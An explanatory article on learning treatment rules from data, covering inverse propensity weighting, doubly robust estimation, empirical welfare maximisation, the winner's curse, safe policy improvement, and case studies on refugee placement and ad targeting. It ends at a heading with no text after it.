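# Guaranteed improvement or highest estimated value: two ways to learn treatment rules from data

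## Treatment rules, estimated value and why the best-looking rule disappoints

A treatment rule, often called a policy in the literature, maps a person's recorded characteristics to a treatment, or to probabilities of several treatments. For example, a hospital might give a certain drug to everyone over 65, or an employment agency might offer counselling to people who have been out of work for six months. In *Efficient Policy Learning*, Athey and Wager (2018) trace the econometric study of how to learn such rules from data to Charles Manski's 2004 work. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked on the same problem in parallel.

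One common way to use the data is to estimate how well each candidate rule would do and adopt the one with the highest estimate. Another is to keep the current rule unless the data show, at a chosen error level, that a new one is better. The two methods usually lead to the same decision when data are plentiful and effects are large, but they often differ when the data are noisy, largely because the highest of several noisy estimates is on average too high.

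### A clinic with two drugs

Take an imaginary clinic that has a standard drug and a new drug for the same infection. It records one thing about each patient, whether they are older or younger than 65, and half of its patients are older. The outcome is recovery within two weeks. The true chances of recovery, which nobody at the clinic knows, are these:

| | Standard drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
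| Older patients | 50% | 60% |
| Younger patients | 80% | 70% |

The baseline, which a new rule has to beat, is the current rule of giving everyone the standard drug. A rule's value is the average outcome if it were applied to the whole population, so the baseline's value is half of 50% plus half of 80%, or 65%. A rule's improvement is its value minus the baseline's. Giving the new drug only to older patients has a value of 70%, an improvement of 5 percentage points. Giving it to everyone has a value of 65%, which is no improvement, and giving it only to younger patients has a value of 60%, an improvement of minus 5 points.

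Regret is the value of the best available rule minus the value of the rule chosen. The older-patients rule has a regret of zero, the baseline and the new-drug-for-all rule have 5 points each, and the younger-patients rule has 10. Improvement instead compares the chosen rule with what the clinic was already doing.

The clinic needs data to learn any of this. Suppose it runs a randomised trial in which older patients get the new drug with probability 1/2 and younger patients with probability 1/4. A treatment's propensity is the probability that a given person receives it. Here are six of the patients, with the weights that two of the rules give them.

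| Patient | Age | Drug received | Recovered | Propensity of that drug | Weight, new drug for older only | Weight, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older | New | Yes | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Older | New | No | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Older | Standard | No | 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Younger | Standard | Yes | 3/4 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 5 | Younger | Standard | Yes | 3/4 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 6 | Younger | New | No | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

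The weights come from inverse propensity weighting (IPW). To estimate the value of a rule, keep the patients who happened to get the drug that the rule would have given them, and divide each one's outcome by the propensity of that drug. Half of the older patients got the new drug, so each of them has to stand in for two. In symbols, where $X_i$ is what the clinic recorded about patient $i$, $A_i$ the drug received, $Y_i$ the outcome, $\pi$ the rule and $e(a\mid x)$ the propensity of drug $a$ for a patient of type $x$:

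$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=\pi(X_i)\}\,Y_i}{e(A_i\mid X_i)}$$

For the older-patients rule the sum is (2 + 0 + 4/3 + 4/3)/6, or about 0.78. For the baseline it is (0 + 4/3 + 4/3)/6, or about 0.44. The estimated improvement is 33 points, while the true improvement is 5 points. Patients 4 and 5 count equally under both rules and cancel, so the whole difference comes from patient 1's recovery. The estimator is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the trial it would average out at the true value, but in any one small trial it can be far off.

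In *Who should be treated?*, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017) warn applied researchers that adding the same constant to every outcome can change how IPW compares rules in a finite sample. It should make no difference, but the weights under different rules do not add up to the same total. For the six patients, coding recovery as 2 and non-recovery as 1 raises the estimated improvement from 33 points to 67. Kitagawa and Tetenov recommend first subtracting the sample mean from every outcome, which here gives an improvement of 17 points.

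A further step is to bring in a model that predicts outcomes. The doubly robust or augmented estimate (AIPW) begins with the model's prediction $\hat\mu(a,x)$ of the outcome for each patient under the rule, and then uses IPW only on the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{AIPW}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu(\pi(X_i),X_i)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=\pi(X_i)\}}{e(A_i\mid X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-\hat\mu(A_i,X_i)\bigr)\right]$$

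Suppose a model fitted on other patients predicts the true recovery chances in the first table. The estimate for the older-patients rule becomes 0.72, the estimate for the baseline 0.57, and the improvement 15 points. That improvement is still too high, but it is much closer to the true value because the errors left after a good prediction are smaller than the raw outcomes. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is consistent, meaning that it converges on the true value as data accumulate, if either the propensities or the model is correct. If the propensities are correct, the second term removes the model's errors on average, and if the model is correct, the leftover errors average zero regardless of their weights. There is no such protection if both are wrong, and scoring a rule on the model's predictions alone gives no protection against a wrong model.

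### What the records must satisfy

These formulas recover a rule's value only under assumptions about how the records were produced. The most contentious is that there is no hidden confounding: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, which drug they got must be unrelated to how they would have fared on either one. The clinic's trial meets this assumption because it assigned the drugs at random. If doctors had chosen instead, they might have given the new drug to older patients who looked sturdy. Sturdiness was not recorded, so an analyst would mistake its effect for the drug's. Adding more patients would not help, because the estimate would still converge on the wrong number. Kitagawa and Tetenov call the assumption untestable and often controversial in observational studies, which use records of ordinary practice.

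Overlap requires that every kind of person had a positive chance of getting every treatment. If no older patient ever got the new drug, the sum for the older-patients rule contains no older patients. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, note that without overlap their tests are impossible even with infinite data. Near-failures of overlap are also a problem, because a patient who got a drug with a propensity of 1/100 enters the sum with a weight of 100, and one such recovery can decide which rule looks best. Unlike confounding, poor overlap shows up in the records, at least when there are few characteristics.

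The third assumption, no interference, is that one person's outcome does not depend on another person's treatment. This can fail for an infection. If the new drug clears the infection sooner, the neighbours of treated patients may never catch it, and a comparison of treated with untreated patients would miss part of the benefit. Randomising individual patients does not solve this problem, and it does not make the trial's patients resemble next year's. Kitagawa and Tetenov separately assume that the people in the data come from the same population as the people the rule will apply to.

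### Choosing the highest estimate

With an estimate for every candidate rule in hand, the obvious move is to take the highest. Kitagawa and Tetenov named this empirical welfare maximisation (EWM) in a paper that appeared in *Econometrica* in 2018. Formally, for a class $\Pi$ of permitted rules,

$$\hat\pi_{\text{EWM}}\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\hat V(\pi).$$

The clinic's class has four rules. Their IPW estimates on the six patients are 0.78 (new drug for the older), 0.44 (the baseline), 0.33 (new drug for all) and 0 (new drug for the younger), so EWM picks the first, which is in fact the best. In real applications the class is usually larger, and deciding which rules to allow is part of the policy. The class might be limited to rules that use only verifiable characteristics, that fit a budget, or that an official can apply from a short form.

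The main theoretical result in favour of EWM is a bound on its regret. Write $\pi^*$ for the best rule in the class, $M$ for the range of the outcome and $\kappa$ for the smallest propensity. The last ingredient, $v$, is the VC-dimension of the class, the largest number of people whom its rules can sort into treated and untreated in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. A straight-line cutoff on two characteristics has a VC-dimension of 3. With known propensities, Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that

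$$\mathbb E\bigl[V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi_{\text{EWM}})\bigr]\le C\,\frac{M}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}$$

for some fixed constant $C$, whatever the distribution of the data, so long as it satisfies the assumptions. The argument is short. The rule that EWM picks has an estimated value at least as high as the estimate for $\pi^*$. If it is nevertheless truly worse, estimation error must account for the whole gap, and the gap cannot exceed the error in one estimate plus the error in the other. Regret is therefore at most twice the largest error anywhere in the class, and the theory of empirical processes shows that this largest error shrinks like $\sqrt{v/n}$. Kitagawa and Tetenov also prove a converse: in the worst case no procedure of any kind can make regret shrink at a faster rate.

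That result assumes known propensities. With records of ordinary practice, analysts must estimate them, and the rate that Kitagawa and Tetenov can guarantee for their method is then generally slower. Athey and Wager recover the $\sqrt{v/n}$ rate by maximising the AIPW estimate instead, taking each person's prediction and propensity from models fitted on other people. Their result holds only as the sample grows large, whereas Kitagawa and Tetenov's holds at every sample size. The survey *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) adds that Athey and Wager's framework allows the class of rules to become more complex as data accumulate, provided its VC-dimension grows more slowly than the square root of the sample size.

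The bound on EWM's average regret halves when the trial has four times as many patients. It does not measure the regret in the trial just run, and it does not compare the chosen rule with the baseline. If the baseline is already the best rule in the class, every departure from it does harm, but EWM can depart from it in nearly every trial while its average regret stays well within the bound. The bound also does not limit how far the winning rule's estimated value can be from its true value.

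Kitagawa and Tetenov's own application shows that EWM can recommend a rule even when the data don't establish that it is worth its cost. They use the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, a randomised experiment in the United States with 11,204 adults. Two thirds of them became eligible for training and job-search help. The rules can depend on years of education and earnings in the previous year. Compared with offering the programme to nobody, offering it to everybody raises estimated earnings over 30 months by $1,157 per person. The best straight-line rule offers it to 90% of people and has an estimated gain of $1,408. After subtracting the programme's cost of $774 for each person assigned to it, the gains are $385 and $712 respectively, and the 95% confidence interval for the straight-line rule runs from minus $107 to $1,532. EWM still recommends that rule because it doesn't use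 the interval to choose, whereas a government that wanted to be 97.5% sure of recovering its costs would have rejected it.

### Why the winner's estimate is too high

The clinic would like to maximise $V$ but can only maximise its estimate, $\hat V$. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls this "as-if" optimisation, Manski's term for acting as if the estimates were accurate. Whether substituting $\hat V$ for $V$ is harmless depends on what else the clinic does with the estimate.

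Every estimate is the true value plus an error, so picking the option with the highest estimate favors options that are good and options that got lucky. Smith and Winkler (2006) analyze this effect for decision analysis in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options each have a true value of zero, and each has an independent, unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1 (the typical size of an estimate's error), the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Anyone who picks that option and believes its estimate should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The general reason is Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected value of the larger of two estimates is at least as great as the larger of their expected values. The effect's older name, the winner's curse, comes from auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize the most.

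The effect weakens when one option really is better than the rest, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their simulation uses three options with equally spaced true values. When neighbouring values are one standard error apart, their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54, where the original paper had 0.22. The figure falls to 0.21 at two standard errors and 0.07 at three. At these three spacings, the chooser finds the best option 73%, 92% and 98% of the time.

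Andrew Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the naive estimate of the chosen option's value is inflated, but the decision itself need not be bad. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) expresses this as an identity: the winning estimate minus the winner's true value equals the winning estimate minus the best option's true value, plus the regret. In the clinic example, the winning estimate was 0.78 and the winner's true value was 0.70. The winner was also the best rule, so the regret is zero and both differences are 0.08.

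The same paper compares methods of correction in simulated experiments, and the ranking depends on the goal. Taking the highest raw estimate was best for keeping regret low whenever the treatments differed at all. Cross-fitting, which uses separate data to pick the winner and to value it, was best for estimating what the winner would deliver when the treatments were similar. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, show that conventional confidence intervals are unreliable for an option selected using the same data, and construct intervals that remain valid. Smith and Winkler prefer a Bayesian remedy, which shrinks each estimate towards what one expected beforehand.

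### Twenty rules that change nothing

An example with more candidates shows how much selection can distort a decision about the baseline. Suppose the clinic records enough about its patients to define twenty new rules, each with exactly the same value as the baseline. The data give an unbiased estimate of each rule's improvement, with independent normal errors and a standard error of 2 percentage points.

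The highest of twenty independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.87. Multiply by 2 points, and the best-looking rule appears on average to be 3.7 points better than the baseline. With a hundred such rules the figure would be 5.0 points and with a thousand about 6.5, so the inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, but it does keep growing. (Independence makes the example worse than many real cases. Rules that treat nearly the same people share most of their errors, and the best of twenty near-copies is hardly inflated at all.)

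EWM chooses among the twenty rules and the baseline, so it keeps the baseline only if all twenty estimates are negative, which happens about once in a million trials. Its regret is zero because every rule in this example is exactly as good as the baseline. But the clinic has still retrained its staff for no benefit and told its board to expect a gain of 3.7 points.

Testing each rule separately for significance does not adequately protect a clinic choosing among twenty useless rules. The usual one-sided 5% test accepts a rule whose estimated improvement is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, here 3.29 points. Each useless rule has a one in twenty chance of passing. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, about 36%, so a clinic that adopts the best of the rules that pass has a 64% chance of adopting a useless one.

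### Requiring a guarantee

The rival criterion puts the limit on the procedure as a whole, search included. Let $\pi_0$ be the baseline and $\hat\pi$ whatever rule the procedure returns. Safe policy improvement requires that

$$\Pr\bigl(V(\hat\pi)<V(\pi_0)\bigr)\le\delta$$

for every distribution of the data that satisfies the assumptions, with $\delta$ the error level. When no candidate passes, the procedure returns $\pi_0$, and since the baseline cannot be worse than itself, that answer never counts as an error. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, who work on sequences of decisions, set the bar as a number, a performance level that the user picks, and their algorithm outputs "No Solution Found" if it cannot clear it. Cho and colleagues compare the new rule with the baseline rule directly. That matters when the baseline's own value is uncertain,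 because a fixed number hides the uncertainty. They also ask for the guarantee only in the limit of large samples. Bounds that hold at every sample size exist, but they tend to be so cautious that good rules fail.

The value of a rule is a fixed number, so the probability in the definition comes from the randomness of the data. This means $\delta$ refers to the share of all runs of the procedure that end in adopting a worse rule, not the share of adoptions that are wrong. If a hundred clinics each test one slightly harmful rule at 5%, about five will adopt it, and all five will be wrong. A procedure that always returns the baseline trivially satisfies the definition. To be useful, a safe procedure also needs power, the probability that it adopts a new rule when a better one exists.

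None of the twenty rules above is worse than the baseline, so adopting one cannot be a false adoption. If the value of each rule were a hundredth of a point lower, the 64% would barely change, but every adoption would be false, and the false adoption rate would be nearly thirteen times the 5% that the criterion allows. There are several ways to bring the rate back to 5%.

Thomas and colleagues search a fifth of the records for a single candidate rule and test it once on the other four fifths. In the clinic's case, estimates from the search fifth have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the candidate will appear there to beat the baseline by some 8.3 points on average. The remaining records played no part in choosing it, so its expected improvement on them is zero. A single test at the 5% level then has a 5% error rate, however many rules the search considered. The drawback is that both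 steps use fewer patients. With four fifths of the patients, the standard error of the test is 2.24 points instead of 2, so the improvement needed to pass rises from 3.29 to 3.68 points, and a search on only a fifth of the patients will often pick the wrong candidate. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, object that such splitting fixes only the evaluation, because if the search has produced an ineffective rule, a valid test will reject it without supplying a better one.

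The alternative is to use all the data for every rule and apply a stricter test to each. If $k$ tests each have an error rate of at most $\delta$, the chance of any error among them is at most $k\delta$. Thomas (2017) states this bound in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, while correcting a mistake in the original paper. Running each of the twenty tests at 0.25% therefore keeps the chance of any error within 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. The critical value rises from 1.645 to about 2.8, and the estimated gain a rule needs to pass rises from 3.3 points to 5.6. A rule that is truly 4 points better than the baseline, a large gain in most clinics, would now usually fail. When the candidate rules are similar, a procedure that accounts for their correlations can use a lower threshold.

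The last device accounts for uncertainty when choosing a rule. It scores each rule by its estimated improvement minus $k$ standard errors, scores the baseline zero, and picks the option with the highest score. Chernozhukov and colleagues study rules of this form, which include EWM as the case $k=0$. When all the standard errors are equal, as they are for the twenty rules, the penalty does not change the ranking, and $k=2.8$ gives the same decisions as the stricter test. When the standard errors differ, the penalty can change the ranking. Suppose rule A has an estimated improvement of 6 points with a standard error of 4, and rule B has an estimated improvement of 4 points with a standard error of 1. EWM picks A. With $k=2.8$, A scores $-5.2$ and B scores $1.2$, so the clinic picks B.

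These scores are lower confidence bounds. At $k=2.8$, all twenty bounds hold at once with about 95% probability, and the winner's bound then holds too, however the clinic chose it. A smaller penalty still favours well-measured rules but no longer gives this guarantee. With $k=1$, at least one of the twenty useless rules outscores the baseline 97% of the time.

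## Matching refugees to cities: large predicted gains where none exist

The clinic's IPW and AIPW estimates both used data from patients who had received the drug that a rule would give them. Many applied studies instead rely only on a model that predicts each person's outcome under each treatment. They choose the rule with the best predicted outcomes and report the average of those predictions as the rule's value. This is usually called model-based evaluation. Two well-known studies used it to estimate how many more refugees would find work if an algorithm chose where they lived.

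### Placing refugees by predicted employment

In the United States, nine agencies place arriving refugees in local communities. Refugees with relatives in the country usually join them, but an agency can send the others, known as free cases, to any location that has room and suitable services. The agencies record whether each refugee has a job 90 days after arrival.

In *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018) fit a separate model for each location to predict a refugee's chance of employment there from characteristics such as age, education and language. They combine the predictions for each family into the chance that at least one member finds work. An optimiser then assigns families to locations to maximise the average of these chances, without sending any location more families than it actually received. They tested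 this on 919 refugees who could be placed in any location and who arrived in the third quarter of 2016, using models trained on earlier arrivals. The actual employment rate was 34%, and the models predicted 48% under the new assignment, a gain of about 41%. In Switzerland, which distributes asylum seekers at random among 26 cantons, the predicted employment rate in the third year rose from 15% to 26%, a gain of 73%.

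Ahani, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement*, describe a similar tool, Annie MOORE, which the agency HIAS began using in May 2018. Their main model is a logistic regression with a LASSO penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero to keep the model simple. They trained it on 2,486 free refugees and tested it on 498 who arrived in 2017. Of those 498, 159 had found work, and the model predicted 157.93 for the placements that HIAS had actually made. With the same capacities, it predicted 213 for the optimised placements, or 35% more. Their headline range, which depends on the constraints, is 22% to 38%. (Requiring an average family size of three at every location cut the gain to between 7% and 12%, where a solution existed at all.)

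### A simulated country where placement cannot help

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested this kind of evaluation on simulated refugees, for whom they knew the true gain was zero. A refugee with characteristics $x$ in location $a$ finds work with probability

$$\tfrac12 f_X(x)+\tfrac12 f_L(a).$$

Some refugees are more employable everywhere, and some locations have more jobs for everyone, but no refugee benefits more than another from a particular location. If one refugee moves to a better location, another has to move to a worse one, because every location is full. Every permitted assignment therefore has the same expected employment rate as a random one.

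The simulation otherwise resembles the American data, with 43 locations, the mix of refugees reported in the 2018 study, and random historical placement. Bastani and colleagues trained each model on 33,000 simulated refugees, used it to place 1,000 new ones, and compared its predictions with those refugees' employment rate under random placement. They repeated the placement for 250 groups. They tried a LASSO regression like the one Ahani and colleagues used; boosted-tree models like the 2018 study's, which add up many small decision trees; and honest random forests, which average many trees and use separate records to shape each tree and to fill in its predictions.

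All three methods predicted gains that did not exist. The boosted trees did worst, predicting gains of around 60%. The other two had smaller errors, but Bastani and colleagues warn that this ranking changes with the simulation's settings.

They also tried a bootstrap, a check that Ahani and colleagues had used. It refits the model on many resampled versions of the training records and scores the same placement with each refitted model. Ahani and colleagues had found that the gains were stable under resampling and concluded that uncertainty in the predictions had not inflated them. In the simulation, 250 refitted LASSO models predicted larger false gains than the original model, and refitted boosted trees predicted smaller but still large ones. Refitting the forests removed most of their error, though in other versions of the simulation their errors were sizeable in both directions. Resampled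 records largely overlap with the original ones, so the refitted models share many of the original model's errors.

The simulation shows that a predicted gain of 41% is weak evidence of a true gain, because the same method can predict a gain of 60% when there is none. As Bastani and colleagues say, the simulation does not show that the real algorithms fail.

The method is also common. Bastani and colleagues searched the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 for papers that estimate a model, optimise a decision against it and report the improvement as a main result. They used a language model to narrow 875 papers to 111, read those in full and kept 55. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of the 53 scored the decision with the same model that had produced it. The survey covers only one journal and doesn't establish how many of the 53 reported gains are false.

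### Why a good model is not enough

Researchers who use model-based evaluation defend it in four ways: the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated; the historical treatments were random; the family of models is well specified, meaning that it contains the truth; or separate data went into choosing the rule and evaluating it. To see why these can all fail, let $\mu(a,x)$ be the true average outcome for people of type $x$ under treatment $a$, and $\hat\mu(a,x)$ the prediction of a model fitted on fresh data. The expected model-based estimate for a rule $\hat\pi$ is

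$$\mathbb E[\hat V_{\text{model}}(\hat\pi)]=V(\hat\pi)+\mathbb E\bigl[\hat\mu(\hat\pi(X),X)-\mu(\hat\pi(X),X)\bigr].$$

The last term is the model's average error on the treatments that the rule selects.

Accuracy is the most common defence, used by 25 of the 53 papers. But an accuracy test measures errors only on the treatments people actually received. The total of 157.93 against 159 shows that Ahani and colleagues' model was right on average about HIAS's own placements. The optimiser makes different placements, and it tends to select those where the prediction is too high. Calibration tests have the same limitation. Nineteen papers cite stability, which means that refitting the model gives similar answers, but a model can make the same error each time it is refitted.

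Random assignment removes hidden confounding from the records, but a model fitted to those records can still be wrong. One of Bastani and colleagues' examples has random assignment, no noise and unlimited data. In it, a drug's benefit rises steadily up to a dose of 0.9 and then drops to zero at the maximum dose of 1. An analyst who fits a straight line through the origin will choose the maximum dose, because the line keeps rising, and will predict 95% of the best achievable benefit when the true benefit at that dose is zero.

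A straight line is the wrong model for that drug, but choosing a well-specified family helps only if the fitting procedure recovers the truth. With limited data, most procedures use regularisation, which pulls estimates towards something simple and introduces errors of its own.

Sample splitting removes the ordinary winner's curse. The most thorough version uses four samples: one to train a model for choosing the rule, one to choose the rule, one to train a second model for evaluation, and one to evaluate the rule. Noise in the second model is then unrelated to the chosen rule and averages out. But if both models overpredict for the same people, the overprediction remains.

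### A worked example with ridge regression

Another of Bastani and colleagues' examples satisfies all four defences. Each person has one recorded characteristic $x$, which follows a standard normal distribution, and is randomly assigned to treatment ($t=1$) or no treatment ($t=0$). The true outcome is $bx$ plus noise. The treatment has no effect, so every rule has a value of zero. Almost everyone is treated; for illustration, let $b=10$ and the treated share be 99%.

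The analyst fits the model

$$\hat y=\beta_1 t+\beta_2 x+\beta_3\,tx.$$

The true model is in this family, with coefficients 0, 10 and 0. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the mean squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda(\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2+\beta_3^2)$, which keeps the estimates stable. Let $\lambda=0.1$.

For a treated person, $x$ and $tx$ are equal, so the prediction depends on $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ only through their sum. The true coefficients, 10 and 0, therefore fit the treated 99% of records exactly as well as 5 and 5 do. But the penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10 for the true coefficients and 0.1 × 50 = 5 for the even split. The true coefficients fit the untreated 1% better, but those records are too few to outweigh the difference in penalty. With unlimited data, ridge regression gives $\beta_1=0$, $\beta_2\approx5.0$ and $\beta_3\approx4.5$.

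According to this model, treatment changes a person's outcome by $4.5x$. It seems to help people with positive $x$ and harm people with negative $x$, so the optimised rule treats only those with positive $x$. The average of $x$ over the whole population, counting negative values as zero, is about 0.40, so the predicted value of the rule is 4.5 × 0.40, or 1.8. The model predicts zero for the historical practice, which makes the predicted improvement 1.8, although the true improvement is zero.

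A second large sample gives nearly the same coefficients, because the penalty causes the split and noise contributes little. Even with four separate samples, the analyst would still report about 1.8. An accuracy test would not reveal the problem either, because the model's systematic squared error on new records from the same source averages 0.45, while the true signal has a variance of 100.

The error depends on the penalty being large relative to the number of untreated people. With $\lambda=0.001$, the false gain falls to about 0.3. In Bastani and colleagues' proof, the untreated share shrinks along with the penalty as records accumulate. If the share stayed at 1% and the penalty went to zero, enough data would remove the error.

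AIPW with the known propensities removes it without waiting. Each untreated person with negative $x$ gets a weight of 100, and correcting the model's errors on these people lowers the estimate by about 2.0. Correcting its errors on treated people with positive $x$ raises the estimate by about 0.2, so the estimate is zero on average. However, the correction depends heavily on very few people.

### Checking the real placements

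The American refugee data allow a similar check. The models were trained on earlier arrivals, so the test refugees' outcomes did not affect their new placements. If historical placement was effectively random, chance also determined which test refugees had already gone where the algorithm would have sent them. Applying IPW to those refugees' real outcomes therefore gives a valid estimate of the employment rate under the algorithm, even if the models are badly wrong.

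The trouble is that few refugees match. If 43 locations were equally large, only about 23 refugees in a group of 1,000 would happen to have gone where the algorithm wanted, and each would stand in for 43 people. At an employment rate of 34%, the standard error of the IPW estimate would be about 12 percentage points, nearly as large as the 14-point gain that the 2018 study predicted. In Bastani and colleagues' simulation, the IPW estimates centred on the correct answer of zero but varied too much to be useful. They describe this as a "medium data" problem, where the records are plentiful enough to train a convincing model but too sparse to check it. (The same researchers' 2025 paper uses another refugee simulation to study rules chosen for their chance of passing such a check.)

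Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied to the criticism in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by applying IPW and AIPW to the real data. They pooled four quarters of test refugees from the 2018 study and kept its models, predictions and assignments. They also built new models for everyone their partner agency placed in 2016. In some versions they grouped all locations that received under 1% of refugees into one, which avoids the largest weights. The table gives some of the results, with placement probabilities taken from the historical counts. Gains are in percentage points above actual employment rates of about 34%, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

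| Data and assignment | Model-based gain | AIPW gain | IPW gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 study | 13.2 | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) |
| 2018 study, small locations grouped | 12.5 | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| New models | 8.4 | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| New models, small locations grouped | 7.8 | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) |
| New models, families placed as they arrive | 6.8 | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) |

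In all ten versions, the IPW and AIPW estimates are positive, and the model-based gain is often smaller than these estimates. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. They are probably right that there is a gain, but the data are much weaker evidence of its size. Four of the ten IPW intervals include zero. One of the four is the interval for the original assignment, which also includes a gain twice as large as the models predicted. The ten versions use overlapping groups of refugees, so their results are not independent. The intervals are also probably somewhat too narrow, because the formula treats each refugee's placement as a separate draw even though families move together.

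Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models did not show the inflation seen in the simulation because of regularisation, which also caused the false gain in the ridge example. Regularisation may have pulled their models' predictions towards the average and so understated how much the right location helps a particular refugee. Such shrinkage can create a false difference between treatments or hide part of a real one, and an analyst can't tell which has happened from the model's predictions alone.

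Every estimate here, model-based or not, also assumes that one refugee's placement does not affect another's outcome (no interference). An algorithm that sends many people with similar skills to one city could make them compete for the same jobs, and this effect would not appear in the historical outcomes.

A high predicted average also does not ensure that a new placement is at least as good as the old one. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* argues that for some groups of refugees, algorithmic matching would have led to lower employment than the existing policy. It proposes using a past group's actual outcomes to adjust the predictions until the resulting assignment does not lower employment in that group. Safe policy improvement differs because its guarantee covers the population the rule will serve, not a past group.

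The 2018 study called for a randomised trial. That year the Immigration Policy Lab (2018), which developed the algorithm, announced one in Switzerland with 2,000 people, half to be placed with the algorithm's guidance and half at random. According to Stanford University, testing began in 2020 and the target is employment after three years. AlgorithmWatch's *IPL Algorithm for Refugee Integration* (2023), in an update from March 2024, quotes the Swiss justice minister describing the test as still under way. Comparing the two halves, with 1,000 people in each, requires no outcome model or large weights. If people were placed independently, the standard error of the comparison would be under 2 percentage points, small enough to detect the 11-point gain that the models predicted for Switzerland.

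## Targeting advertisements: a separate safety test before any change

The refugee studies chose placements first and estimated the gain afterwards, so an assignment with no real advantage could still have a large predicted gain. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues build a safety test into the procedure, using a fifth of the records to choose a new rule and the rest to decide whether to adopt it. They apply this to online advertising, where software picks an advertisement for each visitor to a website and records whether the visitor clicks. The software can pick at random with known probabilities, so nobody has to estimate the propensities. Hidden confounding is not a concern either, as long as the records include everything the software used to make its choice.

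Visitors come back, so a rule makes a series of choices about each person. Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh give an example of why the whole series matters in *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*. Under one rule, the site makes its final offer at once. Half of the visits produce a click, but nobody returns, so the site gets half a click per visitor. Under another rule, the site builds up to the offer. Only 6 of 17 visits produce a click, but the 17 visits come from four people, so the site gets 1.5 clicks per visitor. The value of a rule is therefore the average number of clicks per visitor over all their visits, which Thomas and colleagues rescale to lie between 0 and 1.

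To estimate the value of a rule $\pi$ from records collected under the current rule $\pi_0$, they multiply the weights from all $T$ of a visitor's visits:

$$X_i=R_i\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\pi_0(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}$$

Here $R_i$ is visitor $i$'s rescaled total of clicks, $s_{it}$ is the information on record at visit $t$, and $a_{it}$ is the advertisement shown. The average of the $X_i$ is an unbiased estimate of $V(\pi)$, as IPW was for the clinic.

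### One candidate, one test

The user sets an error level $\delta$ and a minimum value $v_0$ that a new rule must reach. In the experiments, $v_0$ is an estimate of the current rule's value, treated as exact although it is uncertain. The method uses one fifth of the records, the search set, to find a new rule, and the rest form the test set.

For each rule it considers, the algorithm computes two numbers from the search set. One is the estimated value, $\hat V(\pi)$. The other, $\hat L(\pi)$, is a prediction of the lower confidence bound that the test set will give. It combines the average and spread seen in the search set with the number of records in the test set. The candidate is the rule that maximises

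$$f(\pi)=\begin{cases}\hat V(\pi) & \text{if } \hat L(\pi)\ge v_0,\\ \hat L(\pi) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a bar of 0.20, the search ranks a rule with an estimated value of 0.30 and a predicted bound of 0.22 above one with an estimated value of 0.40 and a predicted bound of 0.15. If no rule had a predicted bound of at least 0.20, the search would return the rule with the highest predicted bound.

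The algorithm then computes the actual lower bound for that one candidate on the test set. It returns the candidate if the bound reaches $v_0$ and "No Solution Found" if not.

Because the guarantee depends only on the test, Thomas and colleagues can compute $\hat V$ with a weighted version of the estimate, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people. The weighted version is biased but varies less.

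In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) reports trying a simpler procedure that used all the records both to find the rule with the highest lower bound and to test it. This procedure adopted bad rules far too often. Even with separate sets for the search and the test, he found that candidates often looked safe in the search and then failed the test, because of the winner's curse in the search set.

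Thomas also dropped the name "high confidence policy improvement", because the procedure does not guarantee improvement. An older method, conservative policy iteration, guarantees a better rule whenever the current one is far enough from the best. But on a small grid problem, it needed more data to make a single change than Thomas's methods needed to get close to the best rule.

### Three lower bounds

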